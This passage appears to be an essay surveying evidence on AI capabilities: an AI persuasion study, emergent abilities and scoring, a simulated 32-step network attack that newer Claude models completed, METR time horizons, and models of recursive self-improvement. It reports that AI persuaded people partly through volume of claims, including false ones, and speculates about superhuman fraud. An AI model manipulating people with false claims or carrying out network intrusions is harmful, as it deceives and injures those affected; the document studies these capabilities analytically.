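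Results on Metaculus are also a reason for caution. In May 2026 the best AI systems were approaching the combined forecast of the site's users but were still far behind its professional forecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI system has also won a Metaculus seasonal cup for the first time, but winning a single tournament takes luck as well as skill.

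*AI is Not Normal Technology* says that events are already falsifying the forecasting prediction, and cites a projection that AI would match superforecasters by mid-2027. The July results suggest that even this projection was too slow. But Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better, so their prediction has held so far. It will face a real test over the next year or two, when AI systems either pull ahead on geopolitical questions or stop near the level of the best people.

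### Debate champions and canvassers

Someone who can't predict an election may still be able to change its result. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI persuades people, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of the persuasion.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

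| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the first two experiments, AI moved opinion by 13.9 points on average, while the best estimate for any individual human was 9.9.

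For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours using a tool that let them argue with the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed opinions, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies made much more difference. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those that made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true.

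This looks like a difference of degree. The AI seems to have won by saying more of the same sort of thing, not by finding arguments no person could have thought of. The study also limited the human persuaders, who each worked alone and could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A team with a good library of ready answers might have done much better, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows for teams and simple tools.

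Even so, the participants could not deal with the extra claims by checking them. They could understand each claim, but that didn't protect them from the false ones. Whether they felt their partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

In the fourth experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

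Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers showed a lasting effect on donations when participants received a new offer of £1.

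### Acting against one's own interest

These results are strong evidence against the idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in written conversations with strangers about policy. They don't settle the prediction, which is about people acting against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test, in which participants could give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate of their own accord. A £1 donation is an even weaker test, because the donor loses very little and may be glad to have helped.

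*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and a man whose chatbot may have encouraged him to try to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. If the chatbots did influence these people, AI can sometimes persuade people to do terrible things. But these few cases can't test the prediction that AI will not be meaningfully better at persuasion than trained humans, because they include no human comparison.

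It is also unclear what counts as success under the prediction. Victims of fraud lose their savings because they believe they are about to make money. If an act is against someone's interest whenever it harms them, superhuman fraud would refute the prediction, and an AI that can make many times as many claims as a person may well be good at fraud. If the victim has to know about the harm and agree anyway, persuasion is much harder and may be nearly impossible with most people. Researchers can't ethically ruin people to find out, but they could compare AI with skilled human deceivers in games with modest stakes. Nobody has yet tested this half of the prediction.

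### Many small advantages

Even if there is a low ceiling on what someone can achieve with a single forecast or conversation, they may achieve far more with many of them. A trader who wins 52% of even-money bets and stakes 4% of her money on each would typically have a little more than twice her starting money after 1,000 bets, and about 3,000 times as much after 10,000. In practice her gains would slow down long before that, because other traders would notice and stop offering her such good odds. The calculation also assumes that each bet is independent, but one mistaken belief about the economy could make her lose hundreds of them at once.

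The effect of persuasion similarly depends on the number of conversations. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the US presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If one conversation in a hundred had switched a voter from Bush to Al Gore, about 27,000 conversations would have reversed the result. The typical canvasser in the persuasion study had held about 10,000 in an entire career, so this would have taken nearly three careers, whereas copies of an AI could hold all the conversations at the same time.

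They would still have to find 27,000 voters willing to talk, and Hackenburg and colleagues think that reaching people may matter more than persuading them well. Their participants were paid to take part, while most voters could end the conversation whenever they liked. Because the effects fade, the conversations would also have to happen shortly before the vote or be repeated, and nobody yet knows whether repetition makes the effects last.

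The opposing campaign would probably use AI too. If both campaigns have equally persuasive systems, much of the advantage cancels out. The companies that supply the systems may still have an advantage, since they can decide which positions their models will generate arguments for.

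## Sudden abilities in language models

The species that could have shown how human abilities developed from those of apes are extinct. The record for language models is much better because developers train networks of the same design at a series of sizes and test each one. Researchers can therefore check whether new abilities appear gradually or all at once.

Training teaches a language model to predict the next token of a text, and the model's loss measures how badly it predicts. As developers add computing power, average loss usually falls along a smooth curve. Genewein and colleagues note that such scaling laws have been highly predictive over a limited range, though simple ones sometimes fail.

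Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On many tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then their scores rose steeply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, specialised coding and translation from a few examples among these abilities. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and asked whether still larger models would bring more.

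If language models do gain new abilities suddenly as they get larger, they are a documented case of more of the same ingredient producing something new, which the comparison with chimpanzees could not provide. Developers would also be unable to know what the next model could do before building it.

### One wrong digit

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in ability came from how the models were scored. Under exact-match scoring, a five-digit product with four correct digits gets the same score as a completely wrong one. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, scores rose gradually with model size instead of jumping.

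The effect follows from multiplying probabilities. If a task has $n$ steps, each succeeds with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, then the chance of getting everything right is

$$P = p^n$$

With ten steps, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts success on the whole task from 0.1% to about 3%, which hardly shows on a chart. Raising it to 0.9 lifts success to 35%. The slope of the curve is $n\,p^{n-1}$, so at $p = 0.5$, raising $p$ by one percentage point adds only 0.02 points to success on the whole task, while at $p = 0.95$ it adds more than six.

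Small tests make new abilities look more sudden than they are. A model with a 60% chance of getting each of a problem's ten steps right solves about six problems in a thousand, so on a test with 100 problems it will score zero more often than not. The chart then shows no ability, although the model has a little. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a remedy by Hu and colleagues (2024), who measured very small chances of success finely enough to predict larger models' results from smaller ones.

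A pass mark can create a jump even when a task has only one step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. The benchmark reports only whether that score is above a threshold, so the result goes straight from 0 to 1. Multiple-choice questions can work this way. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 29% and a wrong one 30% gets no credit, but it would get full credit if it gave the right answer 31%.

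### How steep the rise is

The formula $p^n$ explains why success stays near zero for so long, but it doesn't produce a true jump. It is easier to see this by following the error rate per step, which is $1-p$. Suppose each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before:

| Error rate per step | Success at 10 steps | Error rate per step | Success at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 0.3% | 5% |
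| 15% | 20% | 0.15% | 22% |
| 7.5% | 46% | 0.075% | 47% |
| 3.75% | 68% | 0.0375% | 69% |

In both cases, success rises over several models, and the rise has almost the same shape. A longer task delays the rise without making it much steeper. But someone who tested only the first and last models in either column would report that success had jumped from almost nothing to more than two-thirds.

Gaps between public releases can mislead people in the same way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi discusses the claim that AI progress made a single step up with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. He accepts that the public models can be read that way, but says that including the models Anthropic had built but not released shows faster progress instead of a single step.

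If the underlying skill improves smoothly, the abilities that depend on it should be predictable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes experiments with 25 collections of training data. Continuous scores from very small models, trained with 0.01% of the final computing power, predicted with over 80% accuracy which collections would lead to better results on several standard tests. Other researchers gave smaller models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to estimate when it would appear without the extra training.

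These successes weaken the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable. They don't fully refute it, because developers have no partial scores for tasks they haven't thought to test.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some sharp changes remain when researchers use continuous scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have found that the loss on individual examples, and the way a network represents its input, can change suddenly during a single training run.

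*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti and colleagues, 2025) covers a study by Du and colleagues (2024) that compared models by loss instead of size. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level and then improved. This threshold remained when the study used a continuous metric. A smooth fall in average loss can hide such changes, because the average covers millions of different predictions and a new skill may affect only a few of them.

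*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports another effect, called mode-hopping, in which a model's results on specially designed tests swing up and down during training. To check whether all-or-nothing scoring caused the swings, the researchers compared the probability the model gave to the correct answer with the probability it gave to incorrect ones, and the swings remained. But results on ten ordinary datasets were stable throughout. This is good evidence that a model can change abruptly in how it generalises, but much weaker evidence that it gains abilities abruptly, because the improvements kept disappearing. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in miniature models too, so abrupt changes do not seem to require a large model.

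The best-understood case involves a network small enough for researchers to examine how it works. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained the network to add numbers that wrap around after 112, as hours on a clock wrap around after 12. It soon memorised its training examples but failed on new ones until much later in training, when it began to answer nearly all of them correctly.

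The loss on new examples also fell sharply, so the jump in performance was not produced by the scoring. But when the researchers looked inside the network, they found that a general method for doing the sums had been growing gradually before the results improved. The sudden improvement came when the network got rid of the answers it had memorised.

A tiny network that learns one kind of sum may be a poor guide to a large language model, which learns thousands of skills at once. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it is still an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a change in mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that a claim of a sudden jump is stronger if the jump still appears when the metric, the prompt and the selection of test questions change, and if somebody can identify a mechanism for it. Few of the best-known examples of emergence have passed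 all of these checks.

### Thirty-two steps through a network

Whether partial credit is the fairer way to score depends on the task. A translation with one wrong word is still useful, but a bridge that spans nine-tenths of a river is not. When only a finished result has value, an all-or-nothing score measures what the system can achieve, and a partial-credit score measures its progress towards that.

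The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version completed it in six of ten.

The formula shows how sensitive such a result is to skill at each step:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
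|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.4% |
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 72% |

By this calculation, three successes in ten correspond to 96.3% reliability per step, and six in ten to 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points would be enough to double the number of completed attacks. (With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions would differ by this much or more about a quarter of the time, so the doubling itself is uncertain.)

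The steps of a real attack are not equally hard, so the average number of completed steps is a poor guide to the chance of finishing. If every step succeeded 95.3% of the time, a system would complete 16 steps on average and finish about one attempt in five. A system that always completed the first 16 steps and always failed the seventeenth would have the same average but never finish. One new skill could then take it from no completed attacks to many, and its earlier average would not have predicted the change.

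Someone defending a network cares about completed attacks. An average of 16 steps would have made Opus 4.6 look half as capable as a perfect attacker, even though an attack that stops halfway may achieve nothing. Partial attacks still matter, because an intruder can do damage along the way and a person could take over where the system gets stuck.

### Measuring tasks by human time

Counting steps works for a test that someone has divided into steps, but most work doesn't come that way. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a human expert needs. Its time horizon has become the best-known measure of what AI systems can do by themselves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

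1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed, using a geometric mean. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. The AI system attempts each task, normally six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the predicted chance of success for a task of any length.
4. The length at which the curve passes through 50% is the system's 50% time horizon, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

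The fitted curve has the form

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of two hours does not mean that a system works alone for two hours. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also excludes long jobs that are really many short ones, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

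METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a reason to expect task length to matter. AI agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, often seemed able to do each step but had trouble stringing many together. This fits $p^n$, the chance of completing $n$ steps in a row when each succeeds independently with probability $p$.

### A half-life for AI agents

The philosopher Toby Ord turned this idea into a simple model. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time, however far it has already got. Radioactive atoms decay in this way. The chance of success is then

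$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

and the 50% horizon $h$ is the agent's half-life. If a task takes twice as long, the agent's chance of success is squared. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model predicts the horizon for any required level of success from the 50% horizon alone. For 80%, the ratio between the two is

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

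| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 97 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 46 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 4.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 26 seconds |

An agent that succeeds at five-hour tasks half the time would therefore succeed 99% of the time only at tasks of about four minutes. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, as METR estimated at the time, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

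Under this model, a steady rise in the horizon increases the chance of completing any single task quickly but without a sudden jump. As the horizon doubles from 15 minutes to 30 minutes, one hour, two hours and four hours, the chance of completing a one-hour task goes from 6% to 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%. Whether people experience this as a jump depends on the success rate they need. Someone who can try repeatedly may find the agent useful at 6%, while a hospital may still find it too unreliable at 84%.

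Ord's model fitted the early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough to the 0.32 his model predicted, given the noise in the results. The human results did not fit. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicted a success rate of around 6% at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the human results combine people of different ability, which produces a slower decline even if each person has a constant failure rate.

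### Twenty-seven minutes and nearly five hours

The model fitted Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. On METR's original suite of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (rounded to 4 hours 50 in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). Ord's ratio predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon.

How much progress Opus 4.5 represents depends greatly on the success rate chosen. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5's horizon was more than twice as long at 50% but only two minutes longer at 80%. A reader of the 50% chart might have seen a leap that someone who needed reliable work would barely have noticed.

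One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for this reason. He had been persuaded by an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{k}}$$

Here $s$ sets the length of task the agent can handle, and $k$ sets how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate stays constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton found that $k$ clustered around 0.6 for AI models and was 0.37 for humans. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower $k$ than other models, which would have explained its strange pair of horizons. But its estimated $k$ was much like theirs, and he said he was "pretty puzzled".

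The other explanation is that tasks of equal length are not equally hard for an AI. For example, an agent could always succeed at half of the tasks of any given length and have a half-life of 37 minutes on the rest. Its success rate would be 80% on tasks of 27 minutes and 50% on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, which matches the figures for Opus 4.5. Its failure rate would stay constant throughout each task, but the average failure rate per minute would look lower on long tasks because most failures on the hard ones happen early.

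METR's data on repeated attempts suggest that this explanation accounts for a good part of the mismatch. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six attempts at a task would have given the same result only about 3% of the time. A 50% horizon therefore depends partly on how many tasks a system can do at all, and not only on how reliably it does them.

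Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve cannot show which of the two explanations is correct, however precisely it is measured. If tasks vary in difficulty and the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5, failure rates that rise, fall or stay constant within a task could all produce the same curve.

Repeated attempts can help distinguish unreliable agents from hard tasks. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. If the failure rate falls as the agent works, the two-hour attempt should have the higher chance. Zhao found no model for which METR's data clearly showed a falling rate. For the five leading models in METR's original data, the results pointed towards a rising one. The result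 is tentative because it comes from a single-author preprint, much of it derived and written with AI assistance, and rests on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. Zhao also notes that difficulty for an AI may grow faster than the time a person needs.

The answer affects how far horizons could rise if agents learned to correct themselves. Suppose an agent notices and repairs a share $c$ of its mistakes at little cost. Only the remaining $1-c$ can ruin the task, so its horizon is proportional to

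$$\frac{1}{1-c}$$

An agent that repairs half of its mistakes has twice the horizon of one that repairs none. Raising the repair rate from 90% to 99% multiplies the horizon by ten, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.9%. Steady gains in self-correction could therefore very rapidly extend what an agent can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. But the calculation doesn't show that a jump is coming, because the last few mistakes are probably the hardest to notice, and an agent that doesn't understand a task can't repair its work by checking it again.

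### The latest horizons

In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

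The update also tested work that a computer cannot easily mark. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a week-long horizon on software tasks can therefore still fail at a judgement that an experienced researcher might make in an hour.

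METR itself lists several reasons not to read the horizon as a general measure of ability:

- The human times come from people who are new to the task. Someone who already knows the code may be much faster, so a two-hour task may be less work than it sounds.
- Tasks in the suite have clear instructions and a definite right answer. Agents do worse when the work is messy, or when people judge its overall quality instead of running an automatic check.
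- Horizons in other fields may differ by several orders of magnitude, although METR has found similar exponential growth in them.
- Horizons for 99% success would need many more very short tasks. METR therefore doesn't report them, though much useful work requires that level of reliability.

The length of task that an agent can complete 99% of the time is very uncertain. According to Ord, Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted the data only slightly better than his own, but his curve makes that length 20 times shorter. Two people could accept all of METR's results and still disagree about whether an agent can be trusted with hour-long tasks or only three-minute ones.

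The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model that has improved only slightly may seem to have made a large jump if its horizon grows within this range.

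Results from actual work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on internal research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, turning 46% into 21%. The higher observed rate of 35% again fits a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing one type of code.

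Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as proof that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He is right that a one-week horizon on METR's tasks does not mean AI can do a week of ordinary work. But success on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so the figures are stronger evidence against the reported level of ability than against its rapid growth.

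### Which jumps are real

A sudden rise on a chart is an artefact if partial success was useful all along and the rise disappears with finer scoring, a larger test or the addition of intermediate models. For example, a model whose accuracy on ten-digit answers rose from 3% to 35% had not suddenly learned arithmetic. Much of the early evidence for emergent abilities seems to be of this type.

If only completion counts, a rapid rise in completed tasks is real even when every component skill improved smoothly. But the size of the effect depends on whether the system can retry individual steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and must start over after any failure, needs about 29 attempts on average to complete a 32-step task. For a 1,000-step task it would need more than $10^{45}$ attempts, so in practice it would never finish. If it can tell when a step has failed and try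 that step again, it needs on average only about 36 tries for the 32 steps and 1,111 for the 1,000, which is 11% more than a perfect agent would need.

Software often allows such retries, because a program can save its work and run a test after each change. An intruder who sets off an alarm may not get another chance, and a surgeon or a government in a crisis may not either. Small differences in skill are therefore most likely to have large effects in long tasks where mistakes are hard to notice or impossible to undo.

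Such a case passes the jump test, so it counts as a difference in kind even though the underlying skill rose smoothly. The 1,000-step task without retries also passes the new-tasks test, since a system with 99.9% reliability per step would finish it 37% of the time and one with 90% almost never would. This difference in what the two systems can get done gives no reason to think that the better one has ideas the other lacks, because both can usually perform each step.

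The change inside Nanda's network was different because it replaced memorised answers with a method that works on new cases. Cantlon and Piantadosi propose a similar change in brains, where a little more capacity lets a learner find a rule instead of memorising. Such a change is stronger evidence for a difference in the mind itself. It can still come from gradual growth, so a smooth underlying curve is not evidence against it.

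Calling the underlying growth smooth raises another problem. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another, so a small increase in score could reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse. For scientific breakthroughs, going from never making them to occasionally making them matters far more than any later gain in reliability. If the ability has no natural unit, researchers can make the same progress look gradual or sudden by choosing a different scale. Observers can still agree on whether a particular system completed all 32 steps in the attempts and time it had.

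## AI systems that do AI research

Language models have so far depended on people to build them, but AI companies now use their own models for a growing part of that work. If better models speed up the research that leads to better models, progress compounds, and a small lead could grow into a very large one. Studying gifted children or chess programs cannot show whether this happens, because neither designs its successor.

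### From Good to Thorstad

Good argued in 1965 that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". He assumed that the improvements would compound. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues quote him in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and object that the explosion may not follow if each improvement makes the next harder to find.

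Genewein and colleagues trace the idea of growth that reaches infinity in a finite time to Ray Solomonoff, who discussed it in relation to AI in 1985. Yudkowsky popularised the name "recursive self-improvement" in essays from 2001 and 2008. He pointed out that culture had improved what people know without changing their brains, whereas an AI could improve the system that makes the improvements.

The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into an argument with explicit premises in *The Singularity* (2010). One premise, which he called the proportionality thesis, is that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design one that is 10% better than itself, the series has no limit. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the series never gets more than about 21% above where it started.

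David Thorstad, also a philosopher, doubts that the gains would continue. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find, that some parts of research are hard to speed up, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained explosive growth is a strong assumption. They expect friction to eventually level off the growth into an S-curve, but say nobody knows at what point.

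### Two learners

A simple growth model shows what Chalmers and Thorstad disagree about:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = k\,C^{r}$$

- $C$ is capability, and $dC/dt$ is the speed at which it rises.
- $k$ is efficiency at learning, or how much a learner improves in a given time from a given starting point.
- $r$ is the returns to existing capability. When capability doubles, the speed of improvement rises by 41% if $r = 0.5$, doubles if $r = 1$ and quadruples if $r = 2$.

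Suppose two learners start equally capable, but $k$ is 0.2 a year for the leader and 0.1 for the follower. The table shows the resulting ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's.

| Years | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.36 | 1.49 | 3.00 |
| 4.9 | 1.43 | 1.63 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 2.72 | – |
| 50 | 2.94 | 148 | – |

With $r$ below 1, the ratio settles at

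$$\left(\frac{k_1}{k_2}\right)^{1/(1-r)}$$

where $k_1$ belongs to the leader and $k_2$ to the follower. At $r = 0.5$, a twofold advantage in learning ends as a fourfold advantage in capability. The limit can still be large if $r$ is close to 1. At $r = 0.9$ the same twofold advantage leads to a ratio of 1,024, although the leader needs a century to get even to 58.

With $r = 1$, both learners' capabilities grow exponentially, and so does the ratio between them. With $r = 2$, the leader's capability becomes infinite after five years, while the follower's has only doubled. Real capability can't be infinite, so the equation must fail before then, and the practical question is how far the leader gets before it does.

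In the model, the effect of a head start without an advantage in $k$ depends on $r$. At $r = 0.5$, the ratio shrinks towards 1, so the follower almost catches up. At $r = 1$ the ratio stays constant, and at $r = 2$ it grows.

### What lowers r and what raises it

In most industries, new ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that the returns to existing technology are well below the threshold for runaway growth in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades, but Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Steady exponential progress therefore doesn't prove that $r$ equals 1, because an industry with a much lower $r$ can keep up the pace by hiring more researchers.

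Experiments also take time. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that a complex mind will consist of many parts, which engineers can get to work together only by trial and error. It adds that developers of a promising system will already be using all the hardware they can get, so the system could not suddenly multiply its abilities by moving to idle computers. These are good objections to a takeoff within days, but weaker objections to one that takes a year or two, which is what most of the recent evidence concerns.

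Computing power may be the tightest limit on AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. An AI that has ten times as many ideas doesn't help much if there are no more chips to test them on, unless it is also better at choosing which to test.

Even a strong feedback loop can stall when AI is good at only part of the work. Suppose two stages of training each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, and making it a thousand times as efficient makes the whole process just under twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress looks explosive for a while and then slows because the other stage hasn't improved.

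But better models also bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, investment about 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together these multiply effective computing power roughly tenfold a year. Part of that growth depends on investors and governments, and a country can reduce it, whatever the value of $r$, by blocking data centres or telling its companies to slow down.

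### Learning an unfamiliar game

The growth model's $k$ stands for efficiency at learning, where people long had a clear advantage over machines. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. The score for each level is based on the ratio of the actions a human player needed to the actions the AI needed, and this ratio is squared. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%.

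At the release, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Using its standard set-up, the foundation reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% in a second set-up with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The difference between Astra's two scores comes from the set-up, not from progress over time. Only the 62.7% can be fairly compared with other models' scores.

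Squaring makes the rise in scores look steeper than it was. If each system had completed every level at a uniform pace, these scores would mean that the March leader took about 14 times as many actions as the person, Opus 5 took 1.8 times as many, and Astra, in the standard set-up, took 1.3 times as many. That is still a very large change in six months. But the test counts only actions, not the computing between them, so an AI can think at length before each move without lowering its score. The score also stops at 100%, so it doesn't measure how far a system has overtaken people.

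Learning a game is also different from improving the next model. Playing does not normally change a language model, so it begins the next session knowing no more than before. Cunningham and colleagues mention that discovering algorithms that let a model keep learning after release could quickly widen progress from narrow tasks to broad ones. For now, ARC-AGI-3 is evidence about how well AI systems adapt, and only indirect evidence about how fast their developers can improve them.

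### What the companies report

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and since 2025 coding agents have written and edited whole files. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. People still supervise that work.

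OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people choose what to study. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours. Willison (2026) describes a chart of what OpenAI's median researcher spends on AI and guesses that a steep rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model that became Astra.

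| Measure | Change | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many lines in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| How much faster staff think AI makes them | About 4 times in April 2026, 12 times in October | Anthropic's staff |
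| Median researcher's daily spending on AI | Near $0 in February 2026, about $600 in late August | OpenAI |

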